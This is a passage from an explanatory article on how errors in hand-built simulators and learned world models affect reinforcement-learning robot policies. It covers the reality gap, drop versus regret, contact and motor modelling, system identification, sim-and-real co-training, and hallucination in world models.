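# Errors from simulators and learned world models in reinforcement learning

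## What a policy learns from a simulator or a world model

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total numerical reward. Trial and error in the real world is often slow, expensive or dangerous, so researchers usually train the agent in an imitation of the world. This can be a simulator, which people write by hand, or a world model, which a neural network learns from recorded data. Both differ from reality in some ways. Training reinforces any behaviour that earns a high reward in the imitation, including behaviour that does so only because of these differences. Such behaviour then fails in the real world.

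The problem is most serious in robotics. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how skills carry over from simulated robots to real ones, attributes much of the recent progress in legged walking, drone racing and grasping to simulation. Learned models have begun to serve some of the same purposes. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which a robot's control program trains inside a video generator.

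### The reinforcement learning loop

A robot arm that has to lift a mug from a table and set it on a shelf might act twenty times a second. At each step, the state is the complete description of the situation, including the angles and speeds of the joints, the position of the mug and how slippery its glaze is. The arm's control program receives only an observation, here a camera image and the joint sensor readings, which leaves out most of the state. From the observation it computes an action, a target speed for each joint. The motors move the arm, and this produces the next state. Each step is scored with a reward, say 1 when the mug first stands on the shelf and 0 otherwise. After a batch of attempts, a learning algorithm updates the program so that actions that led to more reward than usual become more likely, and the loop starts again.

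The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, written π. It is usually a neural network, and the update changes the network's weights. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to the field, sets out the rest of the standard vocabulary. Running a policy produces a rollout, a sequence of states and actions (other names are trajectory and episode). The return is the sum of the rewards along the rollout, usually with a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less:

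return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Rollouts vary by chance, so the policy is trained to raise its expected return J(π), the average return over all rollouts it could produce.

The discount also determines how much future rewards count. If every reward equals 1, the sum above comes to 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, or five seconds for the arm; with γ = 0.999 it is 1,000 steps, or fifty seconds. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the total weight, and later steps carry the other 37%.

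One more term is needed, the transition model P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. In the real world physics fixes these probabilities, and nobody has them written down. They enter the return through the probability of a whole rollout of T steps, which OpenAI writes as a product:

P(rollout) = ρ₀(s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) π(a₀ | s₀) × … × P(s_T | s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) π(a_{T−1} | s_{T−1})

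Here ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states. The formula lets the policy see the full state, which is a common simplification. A simulator or world model replaces P with an approximation P̂ in each of the T factors and leaves the policy's factors unchanged. So the same policy has one expected return in the simulator or model and another in the real world, and the learning algorithm optimizes the first.

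### Why the world is seldom enough

A policy can be trained entirely on a physical robot, which always produces the right next state, but the first obstacle is time. In *Noise and the reality gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) used artificial evolution to develop controllers for the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. Artificial evolution is a relative of reinforcement learning that scores whole controllers and breeds from the better ones. Each of their thirty runs made a thousand evaluations, and each evaluation took two twenty-second trials. On the real robot, each run would have taken about eleven hours and the whole study two weeks of continuous driving, not counting the time to carry the robot back to its starting place. A workstation at the time finished a run in forty minutes to an hour. Current simulators run thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor. Even at real-time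 speed, four thousand simulated arms would gather five and a half months of practice in an hour.

Training on a real robot can also cause damage. Early in training, a policy acts almost at random, and a real arm that moves at random hits the table, wears out its gears and may injure someone. A person also has to put the mug back after every attempt. Aljalbout and colleagues add that real experiments are hard to repeat exactly, which makes it hard to compare two algorithms fairly, whereas a simulation can start both from the same state.

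Engineers still need the real robot for measurements and the final test, and sometimes for a last round of training. Jakobi and colleagues mention earlier Khepera controllers that transferred badly from simulation but succeeded after a few more generations of evolution on the robot.

### Simulators and world models

A simulator is a program that computes the next state from the current one, using equations and parameters that people have chosen. For the mug task, it would take the positions, speeds and motor commands, work out which surfaces touch, compute the forces between them and advance everything by a small time step. The Khepera simulator is a simple example. To predict an infrared sensor's reading, it traced ten rays from the sensor to the nearest surfaces, computed a/d² + b for each ray of length d, weighted each result by the ray's angle, and added up the ten. The researchers chose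 this formula, then set a to 3515.0 and b to −91.4 from measurements on the robot.

A world model dispenses with the formula. Engineers record what the robot observed, what it did and what it observed next, and they train a network to predict the last of these from the other two. Whatever the network holds about friction, it has picked up from examples of things slipping and sticking. To produce a rollout longer than its training window, the network takes its own prediction as the next input. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, write such a model as

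p(z_{t+1}, …, z_{t+H}, r_t, …, r_{t+H−1} | h_t, a_t, …, a_{t+H−1})

Given the history h and a candidate sequence of H actions, the model assigns probabilities to the next H modelled states z and to the rewards along the way. The states can be camera images, but many world models predict a compact internal code instead. MuZero, a game-playing program that Wang and colleagues cite, searches ahead with learned dynamics and never reconstructs what it would see.

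Definitions of "world model" vary. Hou and colleagues exclude networks that only generate believable video, because the predicted future must change in the right way when the robot's action changes. Wang and colleagues include hybrids of learned and hand-written parts, and they treat a "learned simulator" as a world model that offers repeatable rollouts. Errors depend more on where the transition probabilities came from. A hand-built simulator is wrong where its writers left something out or gave a parameter the wrong value. The most likely source of error in a world model is its training data, which may contain few or no examples of what the policy is about to do.

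Researchers in both lines of work knew of the danger from the start. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, presented Dyna, a family of agents that alternate between learning from the world and learning from a model they build of it. The phrase "ofttimes incorrect world models" appears in the abstract of a 1991 companion paper, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*. On the simulator side, the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 that programs that worked on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. Jakobi and colleagues quoted him in their 1995 paper, which put "the reality gap" in its title, and gave an example. One controller, evolved in a simulation without noise, circled its arena by turning exactly ninety degrees at each corner. The real Khepera robot never turned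 by quite the same angle twice, so it drifted off the circuit and ran into obstacles. The phrase "world model" is older than either line of work (Hou and colleagues trace it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik in 1943), but it became popular in its present use after 2018, when David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber published *World Models*, in which controllers trained inside a learned environment. Large video generators have since widened its use.

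### Three uses of a stand-in

Simulators and world models are most commonly used for training. The loop runs as before, except that P̂ supplies the next states, and the finished policy is then deployed on the robot. Some methods train only on experience generated by P̂, while others mix it with real experience. In both cases, errors in P̂ affect the policy's weights, and nothing corrects these effects after deployment unless someone trains the policy further on the robot.

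An agent can also use a simulator or world model when choosing each action. OpenAI's *Part 2* describes model-predictive control, in which the agent searches for the sequence of actions that scores best in the model over a fixed period. It takes the first action, discards the rest of the plan, observes the world and plans again. The arm's next plan starts from the mug's actual position, which limits how long a wrong prediction can affect the arm's actions. But replanning comes too late if the first action has already knocked the mug over.

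The third use is testing. Engineers run a finished policy in the simulator or world model to estimate how well it will perform, or to choose among several candidates. For choosing, the scores can all be too high as long as the ranking is correct. An error in testing doesn't change the policies, but it misleads the people choosing among them. The error is especially hard to notice when the policy was trained in the same simulator, because a policy that depends on a flaw in the simulator will still do well when tested there.

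Model-based methods use a model, which OpenAI defines as a function that predicts state transitions and rewards. Somebody may supply the model, as with the rules of chess, or the agent may learn it. Model-free methods learn from experience without a model. Newcomers often misread these labels, which describe the algorithm and indicate little about where its experience came from. Papers still call an algorithm model-free when it trains in a physics simulator and treats the simulator as if it were the world. Its policy is as exposed to the simulator's mistakes as any other policy.

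### Wrong states and wrong rewards

At each step of training the stand-in returns two things, a predicted next state and a reward computed from it, and either can be wrong without the other. Write s′ for the true next state and ŝ′ for the predicted one, R for the reward that the designers want and R̂ for the rule that the training program applies. If the reward depends only on the next state, the error in it splits exactly in two:

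R̂(ŝ′) − R(s′) = [R̂(ŝ′) − R(ŝ′)] + [R(ŝ′) − R(s′)]

The second bracket is the error caused by a wrong prediction. Suppose the simulator gives the gripper's rubber too much friction. The simulated mug then stays between the fingers during a swing fast enough to throw a real one. The reward rule correctly gives 1 for a mug on the shelf, but the real mug would be on the floor.

The reward rule can be flawed even if the simulated physics is perfect. Suppose the program detects success only by comparing the height of the mug with the height of the shelf. A policy can then collect its reward by holding the mug in the air at that height. A simulator's reward code can also read quantities that no real sensor supplies. Aljalbout and colleagues give exact collisions as an example, and they note that rewards in simulation and reality then differ. With a world model, the reward is often a second learned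 prediction, or comes from another network that evaluates the predicted images, and this introduces further errors.

A wrong state can make the rest of the rollout wrong, because the next prediction starts from it, but a wrong reward leaves the rollout unchanged and pushes the update in the wrong direction. A simulator may also place the mug correctly but draw it badly. For a policy that acts on camera images, that is a wrong prediction of the next image it will receive.

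### Drop and regret

Suppose a policy for the mug task succeeds on 90% of attempts in simulation and on 60% with the real arm, while the best policy available for that arm would reach 80%. Two different figures describe the shortfall. The drop is the policy's score in simulation minus its score in reality, 30 points. The regret is the best policy's score in reality minus this policy's score in reality, 20 points. If the reward is 1 for success and there is no discount, the success rate is simply the expected return, and the definitions read

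drop = J_sim(π) − J_real(π)

regret = J_real(π*) − J_real(π)

where π* is the best available policy. "Sim-to-real gap" is the everyday name for the drop and also for the differences between simulator and world that cause it. Aljalbout and colleagues separate these. They reserve "reality gap" for the differences between the two environments and use "performance gap" for the absolute value of the drop. A policy that tolerates differences can have a small performance gap across a large reality gap, which is why they do not think that a simulator has to be exact.

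They also state the objective of transfer as making the performance gap small, and taken literally that is too weak. A policy that never moves the arm fails everywhere and has a gap of zero. Some invented figures for three policies, with the best available still at 80%, show how far the measures can part:

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Drop | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
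| A | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 20 points |
| B | 55% | 55% | 0 points | 25 points |
| C | 99% | 78% | 21 points | 2 points |

Policy B's simulated score is the closest to its real score, but B performs worst of the three when deployed. Policy C's simulated score is 21 points too high, yet C performs nearly as well as the best policy available. The drop from simulated to real score matters to someone who must decide from simulated results whether a robot is safe to release, while regret, the shortfall from the best available policy, matters to someone who wants the robot to get the mug onto the shelf.

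Regret is much harder to measure than the drop, because nobody usually knows what the best available policy would achieve. The simulator doesn't cause all of the regret either, since a learning algorithm can stop short of the best policy even when every prediction is correct. Measuring the drop only requires running the same policy in the simulator and in reality, so most experiments report the drop or just the real success rate. These figures are also less certain than they look. If the 60% comes from fifty attempts on the robot, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to about 72%, which is too wide to tell policies A and B apart.

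## Errors in hand-built simulators and how engineers reduce them

A simulator can be wrong in its equations, in the numbers engineers put into them, and in the numerical calculations used to solve them. Aljalbout and colleagues sort the errors by whether they arise in the motion of bodies, the sensors, the motors, or the design of the surrounding system. Each kind causes different mistakes in a policy, and most corrections address only some kinds of error.

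### Time steps and contacts

A simulator approximates continuous motion in steps of perhaps a millisecond. The simplest scheme, Euler's method, computes velocities and forces at the start of a step and holds them constant until the end. For a joint that vibrates like a spring five times a second, this multiplies the energy of the vibration by about 2.7 every simulated second, even though no force is driving the joint. Halving the step lowers the factor to about 1.6 but doubles the computing time. A policy trained with this extra energy may learn a swing that the real motors can't produce. Physics engines mostly use variants that don't gain energy in this way, but every scheme leaves some error, which can build up over a long task.

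Contact is harder to simulate because real surfaces deform under pressure, friction changes with sliding speed, and a contact can alternate between sticking and slipping. To keep the computation fast, simulator writers replace all this with contact at single points, small springs or simplified friction laws. In the textbook law, friction can resist a sideways force in any direction, up to μ times the force pressing the surfaces together. Some solvers limit the two sideways components of friction separately, so both can reach the maximum at once, and the maximum friction along the diagonal is 41% too high. A policy for the mug task could learn a grip that relies on this extra friction, and the real mug would slip.

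Engines also replace detailed shapes with simpler ones when they check for collisions. One common replacement is the convex hull, the shape that a tightly stretched skin around the object would take. Around a mug, the skin closes the mouth and fills the hole in the handle. A policy trained on this shape can't discover that a finger fits through the handle, and it may learn to press on a surface where the real mug has only air. (Outright bugs in contact code, which some policies abuse, are a further problem.)

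### Motors, delay and power

Most simulated motors deliver exactly the commanded torque, with no delay. Real motors lag, and their gears have some play, so a motor that reverses direction turns briefly before the joint moves. Firmware between the policy and the motor also filters and limits commands, and manufacturers seldom give users access to it.

A robot hand moving at half a metre per second travels two centimetres during a 40-millisecond delay, so a policy trained without that delay closes its fingers two centimetres past the intended point. Its corrections also arrive after the position error has changed, so the arm can overshoot and start to oscillate.

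Simulators also rarely model the battery. The torque available to a motor depends on the supply voltage, which drops under load and varies with the battery's temperature and age. A jump learned in simulation at full voltage can fall short on the real robot, because all the leg motors draw current together at take-off and the voltage drops.

### Soft objects and fluids

Most robot simulators treat every body as rigid, but real robot links bend and vibrate, and cloth and sponges change shape where the gripper touches them. A policy trained on rigid objects has had no practice handling objects that deform. Turbulent fluids are also chaotic. Tiny differences in the starting conditions grow until two runs no longer resemble each other, so even a perfect model could not reproduce a particular run.

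Researchers often avoid tasks that are hard to simulate. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists liquids and deformable objects among the things that remain difficult to simulate accurately. In its pouring task, a humanoid robot learned to tip a ping-pong ball, rather than a liquid, from a cup into a bowl.

### Sensors and images

A depth camera measures the distance to each point in view. Simulators usually compute this distance exactly and may then add random noise of a fixed size. A real depth camera has errors that depend on distance and material and persist from one reading to the next, and its readings have gaps at the edges of objects. If the simulated errors are independent, averaging 25 readings shrinks a typical error of 5 millimetres to 1 millimetre, so training favours a policy that relies on the average. Averaging does not reduce the error if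 the real camera places the mug 5 millimetres too far left in every reading.

Simulated colour images can also differ from real ones because simpler renderers model an ideal pinhole camera, which produces no lens flare, colour fringes or the slanting that appears when a moving camera reads its image row by row. A network trained on these clean images can learn to recognise a mug by a feature that real images lack or obscure. Engineers therefore often give the policy depth maps or point clouds instead, which differ less between simulation and reality.

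### Rewards and resets that only a simulator can compute

If a reward depends on quantities that no real sensor measures, the robot can't compute it directly. This is a problem when engineers want to continue training on the robot, or when the robot plans with a model and must score its options as it acts. A policy trained without a model can still run, because it doesn't need a reward to choose actions.

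Exact rewards can also depend on differences that the policy's sensors can't detect. Suppose the simulator penalises squeezing the mug harder than its weight requires, but the gripper has no force sensor. The policy can only learn one compromise force for all the simulated mugs, and a real mug too heavy for that force will slip.

Starting states cause a similar mismatch. A simulator can begin an episode with an object at a precise position and already moving at a preset speed. Engineers can't arrange that on a real table, so the policy trains partly on situations it won't meet.

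### System identification

The most direct correction keeps the equations and adjusts their parameters. Engineers run the robot, record its actions and states, and replay the same actions in the simulator. They then look for the parameters θ under which the simulated states come closest to the recorded ones:

θ* = the θ that minimises (1/T) Σₜ ‖sₜ^sim(θ) − sₜ^real‖²

Aljalbout and colleagues call the quantity on the right the offline replay error. Engineers also use it to judge a finished simulator. A program searches for θ, for instance by trying many values and then trying more near the best one.

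The recorded motions must be ones that the important parameters noticeably affect. *Reinforcement learning for non-prehensile manipulation* (2018), which studied robots that push objects without grasping them, used movements through free space to estimate properties of the robot itself, and touching, pushing and sliding to estimate properties of the contact. The fitted parameters included friction coefficients, contact softness, damping and the inertia of the robot's links. Because the sensors were noisy, the program had to estimate the true states along with the parameters. Some modelling error remained after fitting.

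### Why several parameter sets fit the same data

A close fit doesn't prove that the parameters are right. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a robot that pushes a block across a table, where the resistance could come from a high mass, high friction or both. A little arithmetic shows how completely the two can hide each other. If the robot pushes with force F, the block's acceleration a satisfies

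F = m(a + μg)

where m is the mass, μ the friction coefficient and g = 9.8 m/s². Suppose a push of 4 newtons produces an acceleration of 1 m/s². A block of 1 kg with μ = 0.31 fits the recording, and so does a block of 0.5 kg with μ = 0.71. The replay error is zero for both, and no quantity of repeated 4-newton pushes will separate them.

The two pairs of mass and friction values predict different motion when the robot pushes with a different force. A push of 6 newtons accelerates the heavy, slippery block at 3 m/s² and the light, rough one at 5 m/s². A push of 3.2 newtons moves the heavy block but not the light one. If training uses the wrong pair, the policy will push too hard or too gently whenever the task needs a force other than the one the engineers recorded.

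The remedy is a more informative motion. If the robot lets go and the block coasts to a stop, it slows at a rate of μg, which depends only on friction. *ASID* (Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate policy to find informative motions and runs it once on the real robot. It then fits a probability distribution over the parameters instead of a single value. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) addresses a related case, in which more mass combined with less damping gives nearly the same trajectory. The method searches for motions in which each parameter affects the trajectory in a way that no other parameter can reproduce. All its tests were in simulation, including those on models of a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a small drone.

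Some parameters can't be estimated separately, whatever motion the robot makes. *Trajectory Synthesis for Fisher Information Maximization* (2017) shows this for the two link masses of a pendulum that has frictionless joints and is carried by a cart. The same is true of the pushed block if the strength of the robot's motor is also unknown, because doubling both the strength and the mass leaves the result of every push unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the task depends only on the ratio of strength to mass, but it matters when the block hits another object whose mass is known.

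When several sets of simulator parameters fit the data, engineers can keep them all and train the policy on a range of them, which is a form of domain randomisation. They can also tune the parameters for good control performance instead of trying to find the true values. Aljalbout and colleagues cite experiments in which parameters tuned this way did better than the most likely estimate.

Neither approach helps with an effect that the simulator has no parameter for. If the simulator doesn't model the battery, the search can only account for the torque lost as the battery drains by adjusting other parameters, perhaps the masses of the limbs. The simulator then fits the recorded motions better, but the simulated limbs are too heavy whenever the real robot's battery is full.

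### Learned motor models

When engineers can't write an accurate equation for part of a system, they can train a neural network on measurements to approximate it. An influential early example was ANYmal, a four-legged robot whose motors and control software were nearly impossible to model accurately. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (Hwangbo, Lee et al., 2019) kept the ordinary equations for bodies and contacts and replaced only the motor model, using a network trained on data from the physical robot to predict the torque each command produces. The simulator ran this network for each of the 12 joints while the policy trained.

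The resulting policy beat ANYmal's previous speed record by 25% on the real robot, and another policy got the robot back on its feet after a fall. The speed record shows that the policy could use the robot near its limits, where the assumption of instantaneous torque is least accurate. It doesn't measure the policy's success rate or separate the motor network's contribution from that of the rest of the method. The network corrects only errors in simulating the motors, so errors in friction or ground contact remain.

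### Correcting the whole robot's motion

Many robots cannot measure torque. *ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) instead used recordings of the whole body's movement. The robot, a 1.35-metre-tall humanoid called the Unitree G1, had to imitate athletic human movements taken from video.

They first trained policies in a simulator called Isaac Gym and ran them on the real robot, while motion-capture cameras and onboard sensors recorded the states. Next they trained a correction network. The training program put the simulated robot into a recorded state s and gave it the recorded command a plus a correction Δ(s, a). It rewarded the network when the simulated robot ended up close to the recorded next state, and it penalised large corrections. The corrected simulator is then

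next state = f_sim(s, a + Δ(s, a))

where f_sim is the original one. If the simulated motors are too strong, the network learns to weaken the leg commands until the simulated robot fails to jump, just as the real one does. Gao and colleagues then froze the network and trained the policy further in the corrected simulator. The finished policy runs on the robot without the network, because the real legs are already weak.

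Most of the evidence comes from transfer between simulators, with IsaacSim and another simulator, Genesis, standing in for the real world. Replaying a quarter of a second of IsaacSim motion in Isaac Gym gave an average position error of about 20 millimetres with or without the correction. But over a full second, the error was 81 millimetres without correction, 78 after system identification and 38 with ASAP.

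System identification had mixed effects on the policies. Gao and colleagues fitted the robot's centre of mass, its base mass and the gains of its joint controllers. In Genesis, further training with the fitted values lowered the tracking error on easy motions from 140 to 127 millimetres but raised it on hard ones from 175 to 186. A likely explanation is that the simulators solve the physics differently, and the search could compensate only by changing masses and gains, even though the robot presumably weighs the same in both.

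They also tried a network that adds its correction to the predicted state instead of the command. It matched some replayed motions well, but the policies trained with it got worse. On hard motions in IsaacSim, their success rate fell from 100% to 67%, while ASAP's stayed at 100%. A run counted as a failure if the average body position strayed more than half a metre from the target. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, with errors that compounded as the motion went on.

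The hardware results are narrower. Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recorded clips. The motors overheated and two robots broke during data collection, so the researchers corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 clips. They compared the policies before and after correction on two motions, and measured tracking error, not success. The error fell from 61 to 50 millimetres on a kick, and from 159 to 112 millimetres on a one-legged celebration pose that was not in the correction data. They did not compare ASAP with system identification on hardware, so the evidence for ASAP's advantage over it comes only from the simulated tests.

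The correction also can't repair every error, because it can move the simulated robot only to states that some motor command would reach. It can account for weak legs, but not for a gust of wind that pushes the torso sideways, because no ankle command has the same effect. And since the network receives only the present state and command, it can't represent a motor that weakens as it heats up, which matters because heat was one of the main problems in the experiment.

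### Rebuilding a real scene as a simulation

The corrections so far apply to the model of the robot. In a household task, the model of the room may contain larger errors, such as a shelf at the wrong height or a drawer that opens the wrong way. Real-to-sim-to-real methods copy the actual scene into a simulator, train the policy there, and deploy it in the real room.

*Reconciling Reality through Simulation* (Li, Torne and colleagues, 2024) builds a simulated scene from a phone scan or video. Software turns the recording into a single three-dimensional model, and a person then separates the objects and marks the hinges and drawers. Six people without expertise did this in under 15 minutes of active work. The policy first learns from about 15 human demonstrations on the real robot. Reinforcement learning in the simulated scene then improves it, using exact object positions as input and a simple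 reward for success. Finally, a second policy that receives only real sensor data learns to reproduce the first one's actions, and it also trains on the real demonstrations.

Li and colleagues report a 67% improvement in average success over the baselines across eight tasks, including stacking dishes in a rack and putting books on a shelf. The tests varied the objects' positions and added visual clutter and physical disturbances. Since the method combines a scanned scene with reinforcement learning and real demonstrations, this figure doesn't measure the value of the scan alone.

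A scan records shape and appearance but not mass or friction, so Li and colleagues gave every object the same default values for both. They rely on the real demonstrations to keep the policy close to movements that work despite this simplification. Training in an exact copy also prepares the policy for only one arrangement of one room. *SimFoundry* (2026) therefore generates variants of each rebuilt scene, with different objects, layouts and tasks, and describes these "cousins" as crucial for transfer to the real robot.

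### Training on simulated and real data together

Engineers can also leave the simulator's errors in place and dilute them. In co-training, a policy learns from simulated and real recordings at once. The published recipes mostly use behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to reproduce the actions in a set of demonstrations. The training program minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

L = α L_sim + (1 − α) L_real

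Each loss is small when the policy gives high probability to the demonstrated actions. In practice, α is the probability of drawing the next training example from the simulated set. At α = 1, the policy is trained only on simulated data. *HyperSim* (2026) recommends a value slightly below 1, because simulated examples outnumber real ones by orders of magnitude.

Maddukuri and colleagues measured the effect of adding the simulated data to real data. They used a Franka Panda arm in a kitchen, with 50 real demonstrations per task, and a Fourier GR-1 humanoid at a table, with 20 per task. Some of the simulated data came from "digital cousins", which loosely imitate the real task, and the rest came from an older collection made without the task in mind. In the first six rows of the table, "before" means training on real data only and "after" means adding both kinds of simulated data. In the last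 three rows, all policies were trained on both real and simulated data, and "before" and "after" refer to a correction to the digital cousins.

| Change | Robot and task | Trials | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add simulated data | Panda: object from counter to sink | 36 | 44% | 72% |
| Add simulated data | Panda: object from counter to cabinet | 32 | 38% | 72% |
| Add simulated data | Panda: close a cabinet door | 10 | 10% | 100% |
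| Add simulated data | GR-1: cup from plate to table | 20 | 65% | 85% |
| Add simulated data | GR-1: milk carton onto shelf | 10 | 50% | 80% |
| Add simulated data | GR-1: pour a ball into a bowl | 10 | 65% | 90% |
| Match the camera position | Panda: object from counter to sink | 36 | 56% | 67% |
| Match the camera position | GR-1: cup from plate to table | 20 | 70% | 95% |
| Tune the physics parameters | GR-1: cup from plate to table | 20 | 95% | 95% |

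Adding the simulated data raised average success from 45.3% to 83.2%. Success rose on all six tasks, which is better evidence than the result on any single task, because with ten trials, one lucky attempt moves a score by ten points. The humanoid also earned half a point for picking the object up without finishing. Maddukuri and colleagues tested each policy at three stages of training and reported the best score. If all three versions really succeed half the time, the best of three ten-trial scores will average about 63%. Reporting the best score inflates scores near 50% more than scores near 100%, so it probably makes the reported gains slightly too small.

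The cabinet door result is weaker evidence that simulation helps. When Maddukuri and colleagues doubled the real demonstrations from 50 to 100 and used no simulation, success rose from 10% to 80%. Another 50 human demonstrations could therefore have produced most of the simulator's apparent benefit on this task.

In the last row, system identification (adjusting the physics until replayed motions matched the real ones) made no difference to the cup task, but success was already at 95%, which left little room for improvement. Moving the simulated camera from its default position raised success by 25 points, so for picking up a rigid cup, the camera view mattered more than the masses and friction. Making the simulated images more realistic with a video generator helped when simulated data were scarce. Success on the cup task rose from 48% to 70% with 20 simulated demonstrations, but stayed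 at 95% with 1,000.

The mixing ratio α also matters. For the cup task, with 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations, α = 0.99 worked best. If the demonstrations are equally long, training then draws each simulated one about twice as often as each real one. At α = 0.5 it draws each real one fifty times as often as each simulated one, and the policy can end up memorising the twenty real recordings. Above 0.99 training draws almost no real data, and success fell as low as 60%. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) analyses both this reweighting and a second effect, an alignment between the network's internal representations of simulated and real scenes.

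These results concern imitation and may not fully apply to reinforcement learning. A policy that copies demonstrations doesn't search the simulator for high-scoring behaviour, which may be one reason such a rough simulator was good enough. Co-training also needs simulated data that resemble the task, so it is of little use for tasks with liquids or cloth until someone can simulate them. The simulated demonstrations must also show the right kind of behaviour. Adding 1,000 demonstrations from a digital cousin raised the humanoid's success at passing a cube from one hand to the other from 15% to 50%. When the researchers instead added their older collection, which contained only one-armed movements, the robot used one arm and almost never succeeded.

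## Errors in learned world models

Most errors in a learned world model come from the recordings it learns from or from the loss, the formula that scores its predictions during training. Engineers usually correct the model by changing the recordings or the loss. They can't change a friction coefficient, as they could in a hand-built simulator, because the same millions of weights encode friction together with everything else.

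### How a world model learns to predict

During training, the loss compares the network's prediction with the recorded outcome of each action, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce it. Recordings seldom contain the full state. For example, a single photograph of a swinging mug doesn't show how fast the mug is moving. In such cases, the network has to estimate the state from the history of observations and actions, as Zidan, Pan and colleagues explain in *World Models* (2026).

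Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, describe in full how to train a model that predicts video. They recorded 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking and arcade games, and kept ten of the tasks out of the initial training. In the first of two main training stages, a network called a tokenizer learned to compress each image from about 150,000 numbers into a code of 4,096 and to rebuild the image from the code. The training program hid up to 90% of each image and scored the network on the hidden parts.

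They then froze the tokenizer and trained a second network, the dynamics model, to predict the next code. It receives the earlier codes, the action and a noisy copy of the next code, and learns to remove the noise. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and refines it in as few as four steps. Different starting noise can produce different predictions.

### Thin coverage

The loss measures prediction error only for situations in the recordings. If nobody pushed the mug by its rim during recording, no training example corrects the model's prediction of the result. The network still produces an image, which usually looks as convincing as any other. Hansen and Wang use "hallucination" for predictions that look plausible but don't match reality. They argue that it is mainly a problem of coverage, meaning how well the data cover the states and actions that matter later, and they distinguish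 three kinds.

In perceptual hallucination, the tokenizer misrepresents the scene before any prediction begins. Given a maze outside its training data, it may reconstruct the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a different maze. The dynamics model then predicts movement through the wrong maze.

Action-marginalised hallucination means that the predicted future hardly depends on the action. This can happen when the recordings always pair a situation with the same action, since the situation alone then predicts the outcome. Hansen and Wang test for it by shuffling the actions among the examples and dividing the loss with shuffled actions by the loss with the right ones. If the ratio is below 1.1, they count the model as ignoring the actions.

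Scene-diverging hallucination occurs when the model, over several steps, predicts an event that could not happen. In Pong, for instance, the ball may jump back into play after a point.

### Warning signs inside the model

Hansen and Wang propose three signals that could warn of these errors while the model runs. For the round-trip residual, a program decodes the predicted code ẑ into an image, encodes the image again, and measures how far the code has moved:

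u_r = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

The round trip tends to alter a predicted scene that is unlike anything in the training data. Flow instability measures how much the prediction still changes during the later refinement steps, and inter-seed variance measures how much predictions differ when they start from different noise. Because all three measures also rise when the scene contains more motion, Hansen and Wang divide each by the average amount of motion.

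On about 9,000 held-out recorded sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 in absolute value with the error of the predicted video. The signals were also good at identifying tasks on which the model ignored actions, scoring between 0.87 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The amount of motion alone scored 0.80. For tasks with diverging scenes, the new signals added almost nothing, since they scored between 0.92 and 0.94 and motion alone scored 0.93.

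In the same comparison, the number of recorded frames per task predicted errors barely better than chance, scoring 0.60 for ignored actions and 0.53 for diverging scenes. A nearest-neighbour distance, which measures coverage more directly, scored 0.81 and 0.73. Coverage therefore seems to matter, but counting recordings is a poor way to measure it, and these results don't rule out other causes. Inter-seed variance has further weaknesses as a sign of error, because predictions should differ where the world itself is random, and predictions from one network can all be wrong in the same way.

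### Repairing coverage

Reusing the existing data is the repair that takes the fewest resources. Hansen and Wang's 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of all frames and the 20 smallest 0.7%, so they trained for another 30,000 steps, sampling equally from every task. Squared pixel error in the predicted videos fell by roughly 18%, and the action-shuffle ratio rose by 0.29. When they balanced the data for the tokenizer only and gave the dynamics model the same extra training on the old mixture, the ratio rose by 0.02. The better response to actions therefore came from the balanced data rather than longer training.

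Rebalancing recorded data can't add situations that are missing from it. The tokenizer's squared pixel error was more than a hundred times higher on the ten new tasks than on familiar ones. Wan 2.1, a publicly available tokenizer trained on far more video, did about equally well on the new and familiar tasks, which supports the explanation that the first tokenizer's errors came from gaps in its training data.

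Hansen and Wang then collected 50 episodes for each of the ten new tasks and ten old ones. In one version, they used the warning signals to choose the data. The world model simulated candidate sequences of 32 actions, and a program executed the one with the highest round-trip residual, choosing again after every 16 steps. One test of the retrained models was planning, in which a search program used the model to choose actions and received a score between 0 and 1. Retraining on the data chosen with the warning signals raised the average score on the new tasks from 0.276 to 0.325. Retraining on recordings of expert policies or of people playing freely raised it to 0.362.

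The "real" trajectories in this study came from the original simulators, not from physical robots. There were 50 per task, or 1,000 in all, on top of the initial training data. The repair also depended on retraining the tokenizer. With recordings of random actions, the predicted videos were far worse than a still image when only the dynamics model was retrained, but better than a still image when both networks were. Hansen and Wang leave open whether the results hold for models with billions of parameters, or for real robots with noisy sensors.

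### Squared error on a single predicted state

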